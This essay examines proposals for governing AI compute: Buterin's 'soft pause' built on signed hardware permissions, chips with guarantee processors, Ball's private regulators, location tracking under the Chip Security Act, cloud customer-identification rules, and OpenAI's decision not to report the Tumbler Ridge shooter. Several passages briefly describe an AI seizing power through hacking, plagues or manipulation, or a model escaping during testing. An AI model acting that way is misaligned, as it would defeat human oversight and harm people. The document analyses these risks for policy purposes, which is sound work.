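The essay's title stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin wants inventors to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority. He mentions Bostrom's freedom tag as an extreme case of central control and objects that the risk often comes from the centre. Several large governments funded virus research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

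To show what he means by defence, he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the new virus in a single breath, buildings filter their air, and AIs on people's own computers direct them to the safest restaurants. Thousands of volunteers supply air readings, which cryptography makes hard to use for any other purpose. The outbreak ends within two months because about 60 percent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive. There is still a good deal of monitoring, including sewage tests and analysis of social media posts, but most of it is for detecting viruses.

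An AI might take over by breaking into computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people, so Buterin also proposes securing software and building better tools for judging information. This resembles Tabarrok's case for antidotes, but Buterin worries more about having enough time. The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who warned that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. So he asked which regulation he would support if they were right.

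Buterin's first choice is liability, because it doesn't depend on guessing how the technology will develop. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within a year DeepSeek had trained V3 for far less. Liability rules don't need such a threshold. Buterin would hold users responsible where possible, since they decide what the AI does. He worries that holding companies liable instead would encourage them to check identities, watch customers and lock out whole regions. But some users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that run or build the models. He also suggests making people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

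### A pause that applies to everyone

Buterin calls his last resort a "soft pause". It would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. Every piece of industrial AI hardware would contain a small trusted chip that let the hardware run only if it received three digital signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check.

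The system uses a permission that expires unless new signatures renew it, because an owner could block a command to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner ultimately controls which information reaches her device. If she blocks the signatures, she only shuts down her own machines.

The signatures would not be tied to a particular device, so a set that worked for one would work for all. The chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can quietly alter. The signers then couldn't secretly give signatures to a favoured army or company during a pause, because publishing them would restart everyone else's hardware too.

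Buterin aims for a 90 to 99 percent cut in computing power because a complete stop would require kill switches in laptops and harsh measures against small countries. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months, as Matthew Barnett assumed, two years of progress would have the same effect as a 6.3-fold increase in computing power. By the end of the pause, developers would have about 63 percent of their former effective computing power after a 90 percent cut, but only about 6 percent after a 99 percent cut. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than that, since researchers need chips for their experiments.

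Buterin thinks a year of wartime effort could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He admits that the pause is a stopgap, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer does now. Still, he thinks merely having the switch would do developers little harm. He took the same position when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, he replied that engineers and policymakers should build a pause button for emergencies but not slow AI down yet.

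### Why a switch without exceptions protects dissidents

Buterin himself refuses exceptions because he thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe and that governments exempt them from safety rules by default. A law that orders data centres to close can list exemptions, but they are very hard to create when a signature works everywhere.

The same design protects dissidents, although Buterin does not make this argument. If officials could switch off individual chips, they could threaten a company until it dropped an opposition newspaper as a customer. With his switch, they would have to stop industrial AI hardware worldwide, including their own, so nobody would take the threat seriously. The signers also need no list of users, because they publish the signatures for anyone to collect. The government could still seize the newspaper's servers or cut off its electricity,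 but the switch would give it no new way to single anyone out.

The scheme would not affect small users as long as they owned consumer hardware. Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending it to laptops. The exemption is less reliable for people who buy used equipment. In the 2026 argument over chip regulation, a man who had built a computer from old server parts said he feared hardware that controlled what he could do with it. If he bought a used industrial chip under Buterin's scheme, it would reveal nothing about his work but would stop working whenever the signatures stopped, and libertarians care about control over property as well as privacy.

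### A rule inside the chip

In a report for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and colleagues propose a device that could enforce much narrower rules. The AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, that all data pass through on the way in or out. If anyone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. The guarantee processor can check computations against a rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and block any that would break it.

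To enforce that limit across many chips, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its results, recording how many operations went into them. If three devices contribute 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to a model, the next device adds up the receipts and certifies that the model took fewer than 10 units. An inspector could confirm that the model was under the limit without learning the exact total, the data or the design.

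David Dalrymple, a co-author of the report, originally wanted the chip to send nothing to any authority. Several countries would agree on the rules, the chips would apply them, and no official would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so nobody could later add a duty to report.

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues judged that enforcing a limit without reporting on anyone was probably infeasible, at least for early versions of the chips. A chip cannot observe its user's intentions, and nobody can yet define a safe AI model precisely enough for a chip to recognise one. The enclosure and software would have to be almost perfect. Until experience showed that they were, inspectors would need to examine some devices, which would require a register of owners and locations. To prevent reporting duties from being added later, engineers would also have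 to define "reporting" in a formal language and write the prohibition into software that nobody could change.

They think the closest workable version is a chip that can prove things about its use but has no way to force new rules on its owner. The owner decides whether to send the proof, unless a government requires her to. In that case, a chip that doesn't report on her itself does little for her.

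### What an authority gives up when it cannot see

Buterin's switch and the guarantee processor both limit what officials can learn, and therefore whom they can act against. The table compares them with two more intrusive arrangements that the same hardware could support.

| Arrangement | What an authority learns | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| One signature for all devices | Nothing about any owner | All industrial AI hardware at once |
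| One rule enforced inside every chip | Nothing, unless it demands proof | Any computation that breaks the written rule |
| A separate licence for each owner | Who the owner is and what an audit finds | One owner |
| Experts reading detailed logs | Potentially the training data and the model | One project, judged on its merits |

A rule inside the chip is the best compromise in the table. The guarantee processor examines the computation without reporting on it, so it can block a huge training run while allowing a weather forecast to run nearby. But it can act only on differences that show up in the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of someone who uses an AI to look for security flaws in software. The chip does the same work whether she intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

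A government that wants to stop only the criminals then has to find out who is asking. Petrie and colleagues suggest licences for this purpose. Officials could refuse to renew the licence of a developer who broke a regulation, even if nothing on the chip revealed it. They could also refuse because they disliked the developer. Petrie and colleagues count it as an advantage of a uniform rule that it makes such abuse difficult.

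A government can prevent anyone from training a superintelligence by putting a general limit on computing, without monitoring users. But a general limit that kept a terrorist from using a chatbot would take the chatbot away from everyone else too. People who fear loss of control therefore have more reason to accept chips that don't report on their users than people who mainly fear misuse do.

### Who holds the keys, and what stops when they do not sign

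Bostrom's design required several parties to agree before anyone could use the surveillance system. Buterin's requires all three bodies, which he does not name, to agree before the chips can run, so any one of them can impose a pause.

Requiring all three signatures makes a deliberate pause easy but an accidental one more likely. Suppose each body has a 2 percent chance every year of failing to sign because of a war, a cyberattack or a political takeover. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 6 percent a year. If any two signatures were enough, the chance of a shutdown would fall to about 0.1 percent, assuming each failure lasted all year. But two bodies would then have to agree on a deliberate pause, which is harder when time is short.

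A hospital that uses an AI in a data centre to read scans would lose access to it during a pause, even though the pause was aimed at laboratories. Buterin does not discuss such services, and the signers in his scheme could not exempt one without exempting everyone. The hospital could prepare by keeping a model on consumer hardware, though the model would not be as good.

As a partial answer, Petrie and colleagues suggest a basic set of permissions that would still apply even if a chip's licence or other rules had expired. They compare it to a bill of rights. The permissions could allow clusters too small to be dangerous and specific tasks that authorities had certified as safe, such as running a named model with its safeguards in place. The hospital could then keep operating while developers stopped.

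But somebody has to certify the tasks, and during a pause the list of them would determine which large models most people could use. The certifiers could leave out a model whose answers they disliked. They also could not withdraw approval from a model that turned out to be dangerous, because the permissions protect people only if they are irrevocable. Engineers likewise could not reliably repair a mistake in the software that guarantees the permissions.

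Attackers could also target any switch of this kind. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a hidden flaw in a licence mechanism might let one bloc of countries disable another's chips. They cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One remedy is to pass everything through two guarantee processors, each made by a different bloc, and lock the device if they disagree. Another is to take apart a random sample of finished devices. If an attacker has slipped in 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors test one device in every thousand, the inspectors have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one compromised device.

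Aarne and Petrie would add cameras and foreign observers in the factories, and background checks on staff for links to intelligence agencies. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would look for people who stockpiled unmodified chips. These measures would shift much of the surveillance from people who use AI to people who make and own the hardware. A libertarian should probably prefer that because far fewer people would be watched, but the plan would still involve considerable surveillance.

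Another objection is that countries would refuse. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that one critic called a cut of 90 to 99 percent naive without military enforcement, which the critic said will not happen. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but said that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. That is true, but it is not a reason to expect countries to cooperate.

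Petrie and colleagues have a better reply. In their simple model of a race between states, an agreement holds under three conditions:

- a state that cheats has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race;
- the participants see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody coordinates;
- they do not value winning much more than one and a half times as highly as keeping the present balance of power.

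The condition about winning assumes that the other states discover the cheating quickly, so the states would have to keep watching one another no matter what the chips concealed.

### Ball's private inspectors

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, rejects hardware controls as the basis for domestic regulation, partly because a monitor inside the chip could become a government back door. He also rejects Buterin's preferred remedy, liability, where it would make developers pay for their customers' misuse. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks that under such a rule a company that sells intelligence could face claims over almost anything people do with it. He would keep liability for a company's own conduct, including cases where a model escapes during testing and defrauds strangers.

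His alternative is a market in regulators. A government commission would license several private bodies to write their own safety and security standards and audit the developers that chose to join. A certified developer could not be sued in tort for injuries or losses caused by a customer's misuse of its model. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body found that it was breaking the standards.

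Competition might encourage the private bodies to be lenient. Ball would therefore let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection of every company that body had certified. Careful developers would have a reason to avoid a lax body, because another client's disaster could expose them to lawsuits.

The government would learn much less from the scheme than from most controls on hardware. The scheme needs no register of chips, and the commission would mainly examine the private bodies. It would also cover less, because developers could choose not to join and it would not apply to foreign laboratories. Ball doubts that anyone could police worldwide limits on AI without a global surveillance system over all its uses, and he aims for "a modicum of order".

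For someone typing into a chatbot, the difference may be small. Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring usage for illicit requests and telling the government and the public how people use the models. He leaves the details to the private bodies, so one of them could compete by certifying companies that kept no conversations. But if a customer of such a company did serious harm, the commission might call the standard negligent, and every company certified under it would lose its protection. This penalty, which Ball designed to prevent leniency, would therefore push the private bodies towards closer monitoring. A developer that stayed out would remain liable for misuse, and Buterin expects that liability to encourage surveillance too. Ball suggests that open-weight models could have separate standards, because their developers usually cannot monitor how people use them.

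## The Chip Security Act and tracking where chips are

In December 2026, Congress was close to letting the US Commerce Department compile a list of who owns the AI chips that leave the United States and where the owners keep them. The sponsors of the bill, the Chip Security Act, want to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Neither Buterin's switch nor Ball's private inspectors would give a government such a list. The Act is nearer to becoming law than anything that Bostrom, Shavit or Buterin proposed, and it would collect far less information.

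### The bill's path through Congress

Senator Tom Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require some means of location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. By July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had extended the deadline to a year.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it the same month. According to the Indian news site Asianet Newsable, the bill was a response to a House report that concluded DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips that the US bars companies from exporting to China. Earlier in March, the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions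 of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence law that Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report that Senator Jim Banks' office republished, said that the Senate's version would include it and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. By November the Senate's version contained all three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though the Trump administration had not endorsed them.

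Nvidia had helped get a similar measure dropped from the defence law a year earlier, with the White House's support.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the three bills needed to enter the final package, according to Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg, who cited unnamed people familiar with the talks. As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Also on 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who gave at least a couple of the measures as much as a 65 percent chance of passing, an estimate that now looks low.

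### What Commerce could require

Eastland's sources said that the negotiators had made only minimal changes to the bills, so the best guide to the final wording is probably *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered this version for the House defence bill in June.

Huizenga's text covers advanced chips that companies design or market for AI data centres, once somebody exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary processors and every chip inside the United States. Commerce could accept any of these as proof that a chip has not gone astray:

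- auditors periodically visit the approved site and count the chips;
- a company with its headquarters in the US, or another that Commerce considers reliable, certifies that it has kept control of all its chips;
- the chip answers timed signals from a trusted server;
- some other method shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, or any other country the Secretary of Commerce adds. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Microsoft could probably certify its own chips in a Swedish data centre, while a Malaysian rental firm would first have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable.

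The deadlines have become longer and the duties looser since 2025.

| Step | Senate bill, May 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to use | No such step before the first requirement | 210 days |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days | One year |
| Companies must report diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year, if Commerce chooses to require it |
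| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it considers appropriate | It must, within two years of the assessment | It may, within two years of the assessment |

If the president signed the law in December 2026, exported chips would need a mechanism by December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. The text became weaker between March and June. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), by the blogger Laiba Rehman, quotes the version the committee passed, which required Commerce to make companies report whenever they could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, but in June this became optional.

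However, the government's power to demand information grew. Both versions let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end-user of each covered chip abroad. Cotton's version would have required only export licence holders to supply the details. Huizenga's extends the duty to anyone who helps design, make, sell, guard, distribute or export the chips. It does not limit how long the government may keep the record or what else it may use the record for.

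Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it may "be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely, or a geofence, which would stop it working outside a permitted area. The same clause covers hardware changes for location checks. The word "direct" makes clear that Congress is not ordering these features, but the clause does not clearly forbid Commerce to choose them when it decides on stronger mechanisms.

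A company that thought Commerce had gone too far would have trouble challenging it in court. The Chip Security Act carries over two provisions of the 2018 export-control law. One exempts most decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, although a company could still bring a constitutional claim. The other keeps information companies supply out of public records, which protects their trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to see how officials use the system. Sastry and colleagues wanted judicial review and public reporting as safeguards on compute regulation, and the export-control law provides less of both than most American regulation does.

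### Locating a chip with a timed signal

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the exchange took 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

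The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so making it seem nearer would require a faster connection. Radio signals travel through air at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a cautious inspector would treat a 10-millisecond round trip as evidence that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres.

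A company might say its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server just across the strait in Singapore could check this by timing a chip's reply. A reply within one millisecond would put the chip within 100 kilometres of the server. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, a reply over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply does not prove smuggling, though, because a reply from Johor might also take 30 milliseconds on a congested network. An inspector could then try again from another server, since the chip must lie within the maximum distance set by each server's timing, or send someone to look. Huizenga's text allows companies a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before they have to report a failure.

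Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that it takes from another news site. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. This is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

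The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a small device in Johor that would answer the signals while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Timed signals are therefore better at catching commercial smugglers than at catching a government with a good laboratory.

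### What a location reveals

A company that answers location checks tells the checker where its data centres are, roughly how many chips each one holds, and when it turns on new chips or moves old ones. A rival could use this to work out how fast the company is growing and where it plans to expand. A foreign government might also try to steal the data for a map of the world's largest AI sites.

Nvidia's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, may reveal more than a chip's location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers. The program can read technical measurements but cannot change anything, and it sends the measurements to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the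 system uses these measurements and signal delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be. If the measurements include power use and how busy the chip is, Nvidia might also be able to tell when a customer is training a model, as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does.

Tracking where chips are reveals very little about individuals. The timing of a signal doesn't depend on who is using the chip or what they ask it to do. A phone's location shows where its owner sleeps and whom she visits, whereas a chip in a data centre stays in one rack and serves thousands of people.

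The law would affect an individual directly only if she owned a covered chip outside the United States. If a researcher in Berlin bought a second-hand H100, the sale would probably count as a transfer within a foreign country, and Commerce could record her name and where she keeps the chip. She could not vote against the officials who held the record, and the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches generally does not extend to foreigners' property abroad.

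Huizenga's text does not define "end-user." If Commerce took it to mean the owner of the chips, the record would be a list of companies. Including everyone who rents time on them would add many more people and turn the record into a list of cloud customers, which other rules on identifying customers already aim to collect.

The libertarian objection to searches without suspicion is weaker here than usual, because buyers know the terms before they buy and the checks concern a product that US law already restricts. The objection is stronger for people who bought their chips before the rules existed, if the rules would apply to those chips when they are resold.

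### Back doors and the Clipper chip

The sharpest public argument about the bill has been over security. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors, or hidden ways around a system's normal protections, in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so the summons is poor evidence that anybody had found a back door. But it showed that even a proposal to track chips can give a foreign government a reason, or an excuse, to turn customers away from them.

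A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a company statement that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware and should never have them. He argued that a kill switch built into hardware would be a flaw that hackers would find and owners could not remove. He did not object to software that finds a lost phone, because the phone's owner decides whether to use it.

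Ball makes a similar objection to monitoring inside the chip, arguing that a device that gives officials access is a security hole the government has ordered the manufacturer to create, and that anyone else who discovers how it works can use it. Honest owners would get a less secure product so that the authorities can catch dishonest ones.

Opponents of such devices often cite the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency designed to encrypt telephone calls and the Clinton administration announced in 1993. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy, split in half between two agencies. Police with legal authorisation could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this. Every call carried a block of data that the police needed to identify the chip and recover the key, and a checksum was supposed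 to prevent tampering. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try different blocks until the chip accepted a false one, then talk with strong encryption that the police could not open. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the product, and the administration gave up on it within a few years.

The comparison with the Clipper chip holds in two respects. Foreign buyers of American AI chips have the same reason for suspicion as foreign buyers of Clipper telephones, and skilled evaders may defeat the location check while ordinary customers comply. But the Clipper chip was designed to let the government listen to conversations. A server that checks a chip's location needs only the public half of the chip's key, which can verify signatures but not decrypt anything. Someone who stole all the server's records would learn where the chips were, which is damaging, but not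 what customers had typed.

Ball's argument also does not apply to every option in the bill. Neither an auditor's count of chips in a warehouse nor a signed statement creates a security hole in the chips. The argument is strongest against new hardware and against anything that can change how a chip works.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* applies the same reasoning to the original Senate bill. Manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so an attacker who broke the tracking mechanism might locate or disable chips in American military and government systems. The warning about disabling chips rested partly on a section requiring officials to study how to alter the functions of smuggled chips. Huizenga's text no longer lists that study, or the original's study of how to check what a chip computes.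 The warning about location still applies if manufacturers put the same mechanism in every chip, but not if they supply it as optional software that American owners can leave uninstalled.

Supporters reply that the equipment is simpler than its critics suggest. In *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, ASF and GeoComply argue that smugglers depend on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its real one. They expect location verification to become the main technique, even though the bill permits others. GeoComply sells location verification, so it would benefit from that outcome.

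### What Nvidia said in public and in private

In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, contradicted the trade association's claim that tracking might be infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but that in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

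Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account is one side's memory of private conversations, but Nvidia's conduct supports it. Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, it made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News notes that no outsider has checked the number, and that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it applies to or what happens to a company that refuses.

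Nvidia can defend both positions. Fleet Intelligence is software that customers install and use to show American auditors where their equipment is. It cannot switch off a chip, so it is not the hardware kill switch that Reber attacked. But Reber defended phone-finding software on the grounds that the owner can choose not to use it, and a Malaysian neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips no longer has that choice. Libertarians usually treat a private seller's condition differently from a government order. The distinction is weak in this case, because Nvidia adopted the condition while Congress was preparing to require something very similar, and the information is meant for government audits.

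The software also runs on the customer's own machines and reports to the supplier. Libertarians who distrust the state may accept Nvidia holding the data, but the data would be an unusually attractive target for a court order. Nvidia has not said whether it will share the data with Commerce beyond the audits.

### Too weak for some who fear extinction

Rehman, who supports a treaty to pause AI development, admits to having no legal experience and having only skimmed the issues. Rehman's main complaint is that the bill is too slow and easy to evade. The first requirement would probably take effect in December 2027, and Rehman doubts whether humanity will survive until then. Rehman wants Americans to press the Commerce Department to act well before the deadlines.

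The other objection is that the audits are only "periodic". Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones, because a cheat who knows the date can remove the evidence. The objection is fair, though the cheating would differ. A company that has sent chips to China would have to hide that they are missing, so it would use the notice to borrow chips or set up convincing copies. Comparing serial numbers would expose borrowed chips, but surprise visits would make both tricks harder. They would also be more intrusive, since an owner would have to admit inspectors at any time.

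Rehman would also make the record of locations and end-users compulsory, because it "could prove super useful for treaty verification later". People who worry about turnkey totalitarianism expect registers to be repurposed like this. Congress would create this one to stop smuggling, and an advocate of a different policy wants it for another purpose before it even exists. A libertarian who supports treaty verification might welcome the register, but later governments could find further uses for it just as easily.

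Foster also plans a stronger law. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he intends to introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate advanced chips, and the licence would be verified before a chip could connect. Under the Chip Security Act, a missing answer is a sign that something may be wrong, and officials have to investigate. Under Foster's plan, a chip without a licence could not connect at all, which would allow the kind of selective refusal that Petrie and colleagues wanted to make difficult. Fears that tracking will lead to control are often speculative, but this one is based on a plan that a sponsor of the tracking bill has announced.

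Eastland's report on the final negotiations describes a fight over trade and security and mentions no civil-liberties objection, though a business reporter might not have asked about one. Rehman's post does not discuss privacy or state power either. Ball's argument is about monitors inside chips in general, and his preference for private standards gives him no obvious reason to oppose an export audit. Yudkowsky's 2023 demand that governments track every GPU sold goes much further than the bill, which would not apply to a chip sold in Texas.

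### Export control as the motive

Cotton's bill opens by stating that American technology should be the foundation of AI around the world, that exported chips need protection from theft and diversion, and that better tracking might let the government relax export controls and allow larger shipments to more countries. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Huizenga's text adds an annual report on how the Chinese military's rocket force uses AI. Neither version mentions loss of control over AI or human extinction.

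This difference in purpose determines which chips the law would cover. An official worried about China wants to know whether chips in Malaysia are still there, whereas someone worried about superintelligence wants to know about the largest training runs. Several of the leading developers are American companies, and the law would not cover their huge data centres at home. If tracking led the government to approve larger exports, it could even increase the computing power available for training.

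Location checks also miss the simplest way for a Chinese developer to use a restricted chip, which is to rent one in another country and operate it over the internet. If the chip were in Malaysia, the check would correctly show it there. In November 2026, Commerce introduced rules on this kind of remote access, and the AI Overwatch Act contains further provisions against it. Enforcing them requires identifying the customer.

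## Identifying customers and reporting users

Cloud companies' billing records identify who rents their chips, and chatbot companies also have records of what their users typed. Governments have taken an interest in both.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have to report any transaction with a foreigner that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

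The companies would keep the identity records and certify their programmes to Commerce every year. Clifford Chance (2024) notes that failing to comply could bring civil and criminal penalties. Foreign resellers would have to make the same checks. According to Cleary Gottlieb, an American company that knew, or should have known, that a reseller had not corrected a problem would have thirty days to drop the reseller. The Secretary of Commerce could also impose prohibitions or conditions on customers from particular countries.

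Security Magazine traces the proposal to two presidential orders, signed by Trump in January 2021 and Biden in October 2023. Trump's order dealt with foreign hackers who rented American servers to disguise their attacks, and Biden's added the reports on AI training. Few foreign customers could afford a training run large enough to trigger a report, but the identity check would have applied even to a student in Nairobi who rented a single server. In practice it would have affected Americans too, because a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some proof.

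The reporting duty might not have stayed narrow either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model, and that the Secretary would set the technical parameters. The firm also called the compliance requirements significant. The loss of privacy would have fallen mostly on people who never trained anything, since their personal details would have been exposed if a thief broke into a cloud company's files. A customer would have had little chance to correct a report they thought was mistaken, because the company would have sent it to Commerce based on its own knowledge.

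Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty but left Trump's 2021 order on identifying customers in place. Commerce has since returned to the subject in its November 2026 export rules on remote access to chips.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

Commerce had already attached customer checks to a relaxation of its export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it judges each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, describes these as if they covered chip sales in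 general, but they apply only to such exports to China and Macau. The exporter must supply:

- a description of how the buyer checks its own customers, so that military users and other barred parties cannot use the chips remotely;
- a list of intended cloud customers who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent company is;
- an assurance that a buyer who rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the licence does not name, unless the Bureau agrees;
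- a description of the buyer's physical security;
- a certificate from an independent American laboratory that has tested the chips' performance, usually on a sample.

The 2024 proposal would have left most of the data with cloud companies, but this rule sends the list of remote users to the Bureau itself. The licence application triggers the report, so nobody has to suspect the users of anything. A developer in Shanghai who rents time on an H200 could appear on the list without knowing it, and the rule gives her no right to see or correct the entry. The Bureau may check what exporters tell it "using any methods it deems appropriate".

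The Bureau did not have to invite public comment because the 2018 export-control law exempts such rules. It expected 100 more applications a year, adding 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but not to find out who a Chinese cloud company's customers are.

The rule's purpose was commercial and strategic. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule also caps exports of a chip at half of what American customers have bought. Its limit on transferring model weights would interest someone worried about dangerous AI, but the Bureau did not justify it on those grounds.

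### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then shot herself. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that five of the victims were students and one was an educational assistant at the local secondary school.

OpenAI had closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account the June before the killings, after automated tools flagged it and employees reviewed it. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some urged managers to warn the authorities, but the managers decided against it. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying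 that it referred users to the police only when there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI added that reporting too readily also does harm, since an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

OpenAI's threshold resembled one that Canadian law already applied to lawyers. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a lawyer may disclose confidential information when an identifiable person or group faces a clear, serious and imminent danger. But OpenAI applied its threshold in private, and nobody outside the company could check the decision.

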